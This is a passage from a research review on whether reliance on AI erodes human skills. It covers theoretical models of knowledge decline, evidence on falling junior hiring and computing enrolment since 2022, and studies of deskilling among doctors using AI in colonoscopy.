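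Acemoglu and colleagues suggest adding deliberate noise to AI advice. A regulator would block the advice until general knowledge had recovered, then cap its accuracy at the level that maximises welfare. Patients seem unlikely to accept medical advice that has been made worse on purpose, and the regulator would have to know roughly where the tipping point was before anyone reached it. In the model, better sharing of what people learn also helps, without these drawbacks.

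The result depends on demanding assumptions, including an elasticity of four, which means a 10% fall in the reward for learning would have to cut effort by about a third. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate this elasticity for any profession. It notes that compulsory years of medical training probably make doctors' effort less responsive to the reward.

The main model also assumes that AI supplies no general knowledge, which is unrealistic because current systems can explain subjects such as contract law. In one extension, AI helps people pool what they know, and general knowledge still erodes as long as this benefit doesn't grow too fast. In another, AI discovers general knowledge by itself, as it can in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as formal proofs. The state with no knowledge then disappears, but a state with little knowledge can replace it.

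Another assumption is that AI advice stays equally accurate however little people know. If its accuracy depended on people producing new knowledge, the advice would get worse as they produced less. People would then have more reason to learn for themselves, which might stop the decline in what they know.

Tipping points are fairly easy to produce in models with this kind of feedback, so finding another one doesn't add much evidence. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) derive one without any economics in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, using equations for reasoning ability and acquired knowledge. They describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established.

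### Teaching across generations

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out older people. Everyone in their model belongs to an identical cohort, lives for one period and learns only for private gain. Real societies contain people with decades of experience who teach, correct and write things down because they care about their successors or their reputation. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in every human population anthropologists have studied support younger relatives long after their childbearing years. AI advice doesn't take away these experienced people's reason to contribute, since they weren't doing it to solve a problem of their own.

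The objection is mathematically sound. A steady contribution from such people would work like knowledge that AI discovers by itself, so general knowledge could no longer fall to zero. But if there were only a few of them, it could still get stuck at a low level.

It is also unclear why the contribution would stay steady. Experienced teachers were once juniors, so if firms stop training juniors, there will eventually be nobody to replace the teachers who retire. Adding older experts to the model might therefore only delay a collapse by a generation, unless their teaching also keeps up the supply of new experts.

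### Telling the models apart

Following people who tried to start a career after 2022 would help much more in judging which of these models is closest to the truth than counting junior jobs, which can't settle the question. Researchers would need to record whether these people found a junior job, whom they worked under, and how well they could work without AI several years later.

| Mechanism | Where a gap in skill would appear | What happens if AI stops improving |
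|---|---|---|
| Hiring freeze | Between people who got a junior job and people who didn't | Junior hiring recovers |
| Weaker mentors | Between juniors who had strong mentors and juniors who had weak ones | Growth continues at the slower rate |
| Less effort to learn | Between whole professions, including members who avoid AI but rely on the same shared knowledge | Knowledge recovers or keeps draining, depending on the tipping point |

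The available evidence is partial. Junior job postings have fallen relative to senior ones in US technology and finance. Friebel and colleagues think this fits faster learning better than higher productivity alone, but a long hiring freeze would produce the same pattern for a while.

Ide's evidence on mentors is anecdotal and concerns graduates moving to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Better evidence comes from before AI. Economists who graduated into a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and went on to produce less research, which suggests that a first workplace can matter for a long time.

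For the third mechanism, Acemoglu and colleagues point to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Activity there has fallen as programmers have turned to AI. The decline supports the claim that AI advice reduces what people add to shared knowledge. It doesn't show that programmers then learn less because there is less shared knowledge to draw on, a step the mechanism needs to be self-reinforcing.

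The most telling evidence would be whether firms that run short of seniors hire juniors again or hand more of the work to AI that is no better than before. That may take some time to see. In the worked example, a junior who stays needs four periods on average to qualify. If that takes eight years, each period lasts two years and the hiring freeze lasts four years, so a firm that stopped hiring juniors at the start of 2023 would not start again until 2027.

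## Hiring of junior workers since 2022

In several countries, employers have been hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do. Economists disagree about how large the decline is and how much of it AI has caused, because higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and remote work affected many of the same jobs at about the same time.

### The gap in payroll records

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by their rank on a published index of AI exposure.

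By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in the other three groups. In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022.

The 19% gap compares young employment in more exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, and is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If each group had started with 100 young workers, they would have had about 89 and 110 by June 2026, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Across all occupations, employment at this age fell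 by only 1.9%.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because those in exposed jobs left or lost them more often than before. Departure rates fell after 2022, and the drop in highly exposed jobs was no smaller than the drop in jobs with little exposure. Young workers' base pay hardly changed relative to other workers' pay.

One possible reason AI would affect junior workers most is that language models, like students, learn from written material. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and formal courses, and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The evidence for young workers is weaker, because the result is no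 longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

The employment of young workers also seems to depend on how people use AI. Records of Claude conversations show whether users in an occupation tend to hand over whole tasks or work through them with the model. In occupations where handing over whole tasks was one standard deviation more common (roughly the typical distance from the average), employment of young workers fell by about 10% more. Working through tasks with the model had no clear link to their employment.

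The paper presents all of this as correlation, partly because differences in education could explain some of the gap. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for each occupation's share of graduates halves this to 9 points. The lower figure understates AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, but it is closer to the truth if disrupted schooling during the pandemic made young graduates less employable. Schooling can't be the whole explanation, though, since the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates.

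The ADP sample also contains too many large firms to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ mainly on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The decline is therefore fairly well established for banks and law firms, but 19% is probably too high for the whole economy.

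### Government records and firms that adopt AI

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau study, avoids the problem of ADP's unusual sample by using government records that link workers to employers. It compared industries within each state and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. Here too, the main cause was a drop in hiring.

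The rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young employees. Suppose a firm with 100 young employees hires 30 a year, then cuts this to 21, and its young workforce shrinks to 70. It is again hiring 30% of its young workforce each year, but that is nine fewer people than before. The recovery in the rate suggests that young employment was approaching a lower steady state by early 2025.

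Neither study has data on which firms use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) identifies such firms by their job ads for people to build generative AI into the firm's work. About 10,400 of the 281,000 US firms in the data had posted such an ad by March 2025. In the six quarters from the start of 2023, according to online résumés, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its previous path. The firms also dropped tasks that AI can do from their ads for juniors more than from their ads for seniors.

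The decline started early, when models were much weaker and few firms had built them into their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. This would be anticipatory disinvestment, although they can't test it directly with their data. They also say the decline may prove temporary if firms overestimated AI, but that seems less likely now, given how much AI agents have improved since 2023.

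### Sweden, Finland and Denmark

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly records of everyone employed in Sweden to compare more and less exposed jobs at the same employer, so an employer's bad year can't explain the differences. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 had risen 1.3%. Nearly all of the fall came in 2024 and 2025. Employment in the groups was already diverging before ChatGPT, which weakens the comparison, but for young workers the earlier trend was in the opposite direction. Swedish employment law may also contribute, because it protects longer-serving staff when employers make cuts.

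Researchers in Finland found no such effect on young workers, even when they compared jobs within the same employer. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use at work to government employment records. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that they found AI had changed people's tasks but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the US findings, because the Danish result mainly concerns people who already have jobs, while most of the US decline comes from people not being hired.

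### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing is more expensive, employers hire more cautiously, which hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job.

Sweden's central bank first raised interest rates seven months before ChatGPT was released, which helps separate the effects of higher rates and AI. Lodefalk and colleagues analysed 4.6 million Swedish job ads and found that ads for the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise. They fell by a further 6% after ChatGPT, but this second fall could be due to chance. This suggests that interest rates explain more of the fall in ads than AI does, although more of the fall comes after ChatGPT when exposure is measured with another widely used index. Higher rates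 explain the gap between young and old employees less well, because it opened much later.

In the United States, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. That measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs. Tucker estimates that rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025. The ADP gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

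Interest rates or other pressures on employers may still account for much of what happened in 2022 and 2023. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, adjusted for everything that affected a whole firm in a given month and found that the decline became noticeable only in 2024. That timing fits AI as a cause better than a decline starting in 2022 would, since few firms used AI then. But their August 2026 revision showed that estimates with this adjustment depend heavily on how the data are processed.

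The pandemic is another possible cause, because people could do many exposed jobs from home and employers expanded them in 2020. The position of the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, then fell about 30. The end of the boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, which had occurred by November 2022, but not the other 17. Technology companies hired especially heavily during the boom, but removing them from the data changes little.

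### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the AI explanation. It uses records of 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires has fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019.

For a firm, hiring a junior is partly an investment. At first the junior produces little and takes up a senior's time, and the firm benefits later if the junior stays and becomes a senior. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work lowers the return on this investment because it makes supervision harder and learning slower. They cite a study of software engineers, which found that sitting near colleagues increased the feedback engineers received by about 18%.

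The jobs that suit remote work are largely the same ones that AI can do. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A study of AI exposure alone may therefore be measuring the effect of remote work.

Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects of the two kinds of exposure separately, then together. The table shows the percentage-point change in the junior share of new hires after 2022 for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

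| Comparison | Remote work | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states, estimated separately | −1.69 | −1.34 |
| Occupations within states, estimated together | −1.42 | −0.41 |
| Occupations within firms, estimated separately | −1.88 | −1.59 |
| Occupations within firms, estimated together | −1.57 | −0.45 |

Remote work and AI seem to matter about equally when each is considered separately. When they are considered together, remote work keeps most of its effect, while AI's effect shrinks by more than two thirds and often becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero. By 2025, about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts had shifted from a junior to a senior, relative to hires of construction carpenters. Job ads show a similar pattern.

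The paper also compares firms that actually offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 with similar firms that did not. Over the following three years, the junior share of hires and the share of job ads open to people with three years' experience or less both fell by roughly one percentage point more at the firms that offered it.

Lambert and Schindler tested whether AI appeared to matter less than remote work only because exposure to AI is harder to measure. They simulated a fall in junior hiring caused entirely by AI, then added random error to the AI scores equal to the real information in them. Remote work wrongly appeared to be the cause less than 5% of the time. But errors in the AI scores may not be random. The remote-work measure records what employers actually offered, while the AI measure is a judgement about what a language model could do, and some occupations may have adopted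 AI much faster than the scores imply. No comparable measure of firms' actual AI use exists yet on this scale. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by applying the same method to ADP's records as closely as they could. AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Their study uses payrolls and workers' ages, while the other uses résumés and a data company's labels for seniority. Payrolls show more reliably who has a job, but the résumés cover four countries and far more employers.

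Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the gap among young people in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The fall in Swedish job ads after ChatGPT's release was concentrated in occupations that people can't do remotely. Remote work could hardly have caused those declines directly, so it is probably not the only cause.

In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work reduced junior hiring first and AI followed. The junior share of hires had already fallen by about five percentage points when ChatGPT appeared. Remote work had made juniors harder to train and let firms recruit experienced people who lived far away. It had also moved office work into shared documents, chat messages and customer-service tickets, which AI systems can read. Deming cites Gregor Schubert's finding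 that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI.

This looks a little like a ratchet, because one change in how firms work made the next more likely, but the first change had nothing to do with AI, so it isn't the ratchet this report examines. The cause also affects how easily firms could reverse the change. If the cause is remote work, they could bring juniors and their supervisors into the office on the same days, but that would help much less if AI had taken over the juniors' tasks.

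### Missing jobs and signs of recovery

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Burning Glass and RAISE US attribute the shortfall to hires that employers never made, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

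The method extends a pre-pandemic trend and subtracts the current number of jobs, so the result depends heavily on the trend. A sector with 30 million jobs that grows by 1.5% a year for six years ends up with almost a million more jobs than if it grows by 1%. A slightly different estimate of normal growth before the pandemic could therefore remove much of the shortfall or add to it. The calculation also can't separate AI from other causes. *Rough time for office workers* (Burning Glass Institute, February 2026) blamed falling white-collar employment on automation, streamlining and corrections to over-hiring.

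The estimate covers workers of all ages, so it doesn't measure how many junior jobs are missing. It also appears to conflict with the ADP records, in which employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. This may be partly because the main ADP sample includes only firms present throughout the period, and surviving firms tend to grow faster than average.

SIEPR cites a July 2026 analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, which found that ads for software developers had grown faster than ads for other occupations over the previous year. But those ads could be mostly for experienced developers. Across all exposed occupations, the gap for young workers kept widening during the same year, so there is little sign that juniors have shared in the recovery.

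In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo also report signs of improvement. They found that since language models arrived, the chances of finding work have fallen more for people in jobs with high AI exposure and adoption than for others, but their risk of losing work has not risen more. Their chances of finding work have recently begun to recover. Ahn and Carollo suggest that uncertainty about the economy and about what AI can do may have held back hiring, and that this uncertainty may be easing. If so, part of the decline was a pause while employers waited to see how good AI would become. These figures cover workers of all ages, not just junior workers.

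### Ratchet, long freeze or better AI

A single cut in hiring can produce a gap that widens every year for several years, so a widening gap does not by itself show that a process is self-reinforcing. Suppose a profession hires 100 people aged 22 every year and they all stay, so that it always employs 400 people aged 22 to 25. At the end of 2022 it cuts hiring to 80 a year and keeps it there. Employment in that age group then falls to 380, 360, 340 and finally 320 at the end of 2026, when the last of the larger intakes turns 26. The shortfall would be about 13% in July 2025 and 17% to 18% in June 2026, fairly close to the 15% and 19% in ADP's records.

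In practice, employers also replace young people who quit, so a single cut in hiring would show its full effect sooner. Some of the recent widening of the gap therefore probably reflects further cuts. If the gap is still growing in late 2027, a single cut at the end of 2022 will no longer plausibly explain it.

Firms could cut junior hiring further simply because AI has improved. For reliance to be self-reinforcing, the loss of trained people would also have to push firms to use more AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that in the two years before firms advertised for AI staff, their junior employment moved in step with that of other firms, so a shortage of juniors doesn't seem to have driven them to adopt AI. A shortage of senior workers might do so later, but there isn't one yet. In ADP's records, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the more exposed occupations has grown by about 10% since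 late 2022.

That growth is also why a long hiring freeze remains possible. In the hiring-freeze model, firms take on juniors again only once they run short of seniors, so the model predicts continued low junior hiring at this stage. Most firms could probably still resume hiring juniors fairly easily, because the experienced staff who would train them haven't left.

Reducing reliance on language models will become harder if the young people who missed out on jobs never enter these professions. The employment gap will stay among the youngest workers if these people enter later, but will otherwise move into older age groups as they age. Someone who was 22 in 2023 will turn 26 in 2027. In Sweden, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was already down 4.9% in early 2025, almost as much as for the youngest group. In the ADP sample that goes back to 2018, the gap at that age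 was about 5 points in June 2026, less than a third of the gap for the youngest, and could still be due to chance.

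## Graduate schemes, courses and apprenticeships

A firm that cuts junior hiring one year can raise it again the next, as long as there are still trained people to hire. Lost training is harder to restore. A college that closes a course must find new teachers as well as new students to reopen it, and a year group that starts at half the usual size will stay small throughout its members' careers.

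### Why training can shrink before AI does the job

Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals invest less in skills they expect AI to take over. The same reasoning applies to colleges. All three pay for training years before it is useful, so they have to rely on a forecast of which skills will be needed.

Suppose an accounting firm spends $60,000 to train a junior, after subtracting what the junior earns for it. If AI still can't do the job when the junior qualifies, the firm gains $100,000 before training costs. If AI can do it, the firm gains nothing. A firm that sees a 30% chance that AI will be able to do the job expects to gain $70,000, so it trains the junior. At 45% it expects only $55,000, so it doesn't. The firm can close its scheme even though it believes AI probably won't be able to do the work. If every firm reasons this way and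 AI does fall short, they will all be short of accountants at the same time.

A firm that foresees this shortage has a reason to keep training accountants. If they became scarce enough to be worth $150,000 each, training would pay even at 45%, with an expected gain of $82,500. But the firm gets that money only if its accountants stay when rivals try to hire them.

Students have to look further ahead. An 18-year-old who starts a computing degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030 and may not retire until the 2070s. Switching to nursing is much harder after graduation than before the first term. One graduate interviewed for MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) finished a computing degree in 2026 with $96,000 of debt and was working as a fast-food cashier while looking for web developer jobs. Students who see such cases may avoid computing because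 jobs are scarce today, whatever they think AI will do later. Their motive differs from anticipatory disinvestment, but it reduces class sizes just as much.

Colleges commit to staff and buildings for decades, so they plan around the applications they expect. If they close courses, employers later find fewer trained applicants and have more reason to use AI, which discourages the next students. But colleges that have already paid for buildings and professors have a strong reason to keep using them.

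### Graduate intakes at large employers

*IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026) cites a Korn Ferry report in which 37% of organisations planned to replace early-career roles with AI. It is much harder to tell how many of the cuts so far were made because of AI.

PwC, one of the Big Four accounting firms, has explained its entry-level hiring differently at different times. In September 2025 its British arm planned to cut 200 entry-level jobs, which Mousicos (2025), in *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*, linked to AI. The firm's 2026 intake was about 1,300, similar to the year before. Harris-Davison (2026), in *PwC chief*, reports that its UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, denied that AI was reducing the number of young people firms hire. He blamed economic instability and low investment, and expected recruitment in the sector to rise again.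 But Stan (2026), in *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*, reports that PwC's US chief executive said in August 2026 that the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists. Neither executive is neutral, because PwC wants to look advanced to clients and welcoming to graduates.

A weak economy can also shrink intakes by making staff less likely to leave. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* that trainees at these firms take longer to leave after qualifying than they used to. A firm that loses fewer people needs fewer replacements, even if AI has no effect.

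The Big Four have all recently overhauled their graduate training or are doing so now, and they still spend millions of pounds on it. They know that many trainees will leave, but some later become managers at companies that hire the firm that trained them. Most employers don't have this reason to train people who may leave.

Entry-level hiring at large British employers fell, and then the decline paused. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2025) surveyed 155 of its members and found that they hired 8% fewer graduates in 2024–25 than the year before, but 8% more apprentices, who train for a qualification while working. Total entry-level hiring fell by 5%, which implies that the extra apprentices made up for only about a quarter of the lost graduate jobs. ISE attributed the shift to employers' efforts to find skills they were short of. Employers also differed widely. Tyler (2025), in *Three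 key trends in graduate recruitment this year*, notes that 42% of employers cut graduate hiring and 25% kept it level, so about a third presumably increased it.

By October 2026, graduate jobs at these employers had stabilised, according to ISE (2026). However, IBTimes UK's *Graduate Job Vacancies Plunge to 8,383, Reaching a Ten-Year Low* (2026) reports a fall in vacancies and attributes it mainly to cost control, not AI. Both findings may be right, because ISE surveys mainly large businesses with formal schemes, where hiring could hold steady while smaller employers advertise fewer jobs. Internships and placements, which often lead to these schemes, also fell, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026).

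Imperial College London's *The graduate labour market in Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some large professional services firms need fewer graduates, both because they are under pressure to cut costs and because they have less routine work for beginners.

### Degrees in computing, law and languages

The clearest fall is in US computing degrees. The number of students on four-year computing courses rose by 56% between 2018 and 2024, to 232,539, then dropped by 11% to 206,442 in 2025. It fell by another 12.4% in autumn 2026, while enrolment on four-year health courses grew by 6.2%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). If the preliminary figure holds nationally, about 181,000 computing students remain, 22% below the peak but still about a fifth more than in 2018.

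These totals cover every year of a degree, so the newest year groups have probably shrunk by more. MarketWatch reports that at Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 final-year students are majoring in computing but only 34 in the year below. Students also seem to be leaving the subject partway through. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computing degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14% (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most 2026 graduates would have started university before ChatGPT came out, but could still have changed subject afterwards.

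The Clearinghouse doesn't give a reason for the decline. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) links the enrolment figures to uncertainty about AI in technology fields, but also to the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. The loan limits can't explain why undergraduates moved from computing to health. A fall in job ads for software developers could explain it, and higher interest rates may have partly caused that fall. Some colleges also had their own reasons to want fewer students. Computing enrolment at the University of Michigan is down 48%, but the department had been so overcrowded that staff took steps to relieve the pressure.

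Computing went through a similar decline without language models. After the dot-com crash of 2000, far fewer American students chose the subject, and the number of degrees awarded took about a decade to recover. This suggests that student demand corrects itself, but slowly.

In Britain the fall also began in 2025, but it was smaller. BCS, the professional body for computing, counted 31,670 British students accepted onto computing degrees in 2025, 3% fewer than the year before but still the second-highest number on record. Acceptances among 18-year-olds fell by 9%. Acceptances for AI degrees rose by 42%, or 345 students, which offset about a fifth of the 1,670-student fall in computer science.

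Applications for computing fell again for 2026. *Reading the Trends* (Smart, 2026), a presentation by the UK's university admissions service, shows 13,960 fewer by the January deadline than a year earlier. Each applicant can choose up to five courses, so this may represent only a few thousand people. Law gained 13,720 applications, even though language models can draft contracts, and engineering gained 33,640. If students were avoiding every subject whose junior work AI can do, applications for law should have fallen too.

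Applications for language and area studies, which many translators studied, fell by 4,450. This is weak evidence about language models, because British language degrees had been shrinking for more than a decade before ChatGPT. Machine translation may well put students off, though, since it directly threatens translators' work.

So far, many US computing departments have found other students to teach. Northwestern University doubled its computing staff during the boom. It now has fewer new computing majors, but so many students from other subjects want to learn about AI that the department is trying to hire three more professors, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). This keeps teachers in place in case demand for full computing degrees returns, but a music student who takes one course on coding with AI cannot replace a programmer who can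 check the code.

### Employers that are hiring more juniors

In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, argued that cutting juniors now would leave companies short of mid-level managers later. Hiring those managers from competitors would cost more, and outsiders take longer to learn how a company works. In the hiring-freeze model, these drawbacks weren't enough to make firms train ahead of need. LaMoreaux evidently thinks they are enough, but she also told human resources managers that they would have to persuade leaders who might not find the case obvious.

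IBM's announcement was a plan, and tripling a small intake might not add many jobs. The company had also said in late 2025 that it would cut thousands of workers worldwide, and it expected its US headcount to stay roughly flat after new hiring. So it may be replacing some experienced staff with juniors, which would protect training without adding jobs overall.

IBM is making room for these juniors by rewriting entry-level jobs rather than using less AI. LaMoreaux said the company had to do this because AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). Junior developers will do less routine coding and spend more time with customers, while junior human resources staff will step in when a chatbot needs help. That chatbot already answers 94% of employees' questions without passing them to a person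 (Illingworth, *The Work AI Handed Back*, 2026). The new juniors may become good at handling unusual cases but miss the practice that helped their predecessors recognise them, so IBM could end up with plenty of senior staff who still depend on AI.

Fore gives two other examples. Dropbox planned to expand its internship and graduate programmes by 25%, because it found young workers better at using AI than their older colleagues. Cognizant, an IT services company, said in 2025 that it was hiring more graduates than ever, since AI tools would make them productive and turn them into experts sooner. If Cognizant is right that graduates will learn faster, it may eventually need fewer juniors for each senior, as the hiring-freeze model predicts.

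### Radiologists after the 2016 prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected AI to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American training programmes offered about 1,200 places in diagnostic radiology, more than ever before.

If those programmes had closed in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in 2022, when that year's trainees would have finished a year of general hospital work and four years of specialist training. Hospitals still needed people to read scans then, and the number of scans was growing. AI has improved a lot since, so Hinton may only have been too early, but closing the programmes even a few years too soon would have been enough to cause a serious shortage.

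Radiology has protections that many office jobs lack. Public money pays for much of radiologists' training in the United States, trainees do useful work on the wards and at night, and hospitals need a licensed doctor to take responsibility for each scan report. A hospital therefore has less reason than an accounting firm to stop training people because of a forecast.

Health courses also show how hard it can be for a profession to catch up after training too few people for several years, because it can't simply double the next class. In 2026, Cardiff University asked some students who had accepted places in midwifery or diagnostic radiography (the training for people who take scans, not the doctors who interpret them) to wait until 2027 or lose their place. *A-Level cohort faces unexpected rejections after surge in top grades* (Chan, 2026) reports that more students had met the entry grades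 than the courses could take.

### When small year groups become a shortage

Chartered accountants in Britain usually train for three years, and might take another three to become managers. American software developers typically spend four years on a degree and about five at work before employers treat them as senior. The delay for the smaller groups that started in 2025 would be roughly as follows.

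| Profession | Start training | Finish training | Reach senior level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants in Britain | 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Software developers in the United States | 2025 | 2029 | 2034 |

One small intake does little harm. If PwC's cut reduced its British intake from 1,500 to 1,300, the intake shrank by 13%. Assuming that accountants spend 20 years at senior level, the firm would end up with less than 1% fewer senior accountants, and it would take 20 such intakes in a row to reduce their number by the full 13%. Employers would have plenty of time to notice, but they would need six years to train each replacement.

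For now there are too many graduates for the available jobs. Unemployment among young US graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, close to its highest level in more than a decade outside the pandemic. In Britain, the research firm High Fliers expected the median graduate starting salary to stay at £35,000 in 2026, the first year without a forecast rise since 2022, according to HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years*. The fall in computing enrolment may therefore be correcting an oversupply, and employers who want more juniors can still find them easily.

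That could change once the smaller classes graduate. The head of Neumont University, a US technology college, expects falling enrolment to lead eventually to a shortage of computing graduates and better job prospects. If starting pay then rises and students return, the decline will have corrected itself, as it did after the dot-com crash. If employers instead respond to the shortage by giving more work to AI that is no better than before, the decline will have helped make reliance on AI self-reinforcing. It is too early to tell from 2026 data which employers will do, because most of the students in the smaller classes haven't graduated.

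## Skill loss among people who work with AI

An employer can run short of skill without losing any staff if experienced workers lose their skills (deskilling) or trainees never acquire them (never-skilling). Both are easy to confuse with a temporary drop in effort, because people who have just lost a helpful AI assistant may not feel like trying as hard. In all three cases, people do worse on a test without AI, but how hard it is to go back to working without it differs a lot. Effort may return within hours, while a rusty expert probably needs some weeks of practice and someone who never learned needs the full training.

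To tell these apart, researchers have to measure how well people work without AI before and after they start using it. They also need a comparison group that does the same work without AI, because people improve with practice and get worse when they are tired or bored. They then have to test everyone again after some time without AI to see whether the difference lasts. The main studies of experienced workers lack the comparison group, and most of the experiments on learning lack the later test.

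### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI here is an image-recognition system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, not a language model.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting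 used to the AI.

Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics have pointed out that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. The decline in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, however, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed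 at these centres that winter could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news site, that detection rates fell at several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a real change in behaviour. The fall was larger at centres that had started with higher rates. This could mean that better doctors had more skill to lose, but chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually high rate in autumn will usually be closer to its average in winter.

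Margondai and colleagues also object that the study did not report withdrawal times, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera back out. Without these, readers cannot tell whether the doctors looked less carefully or just for less time. They also note that the secondary outcomes did not decline significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss.

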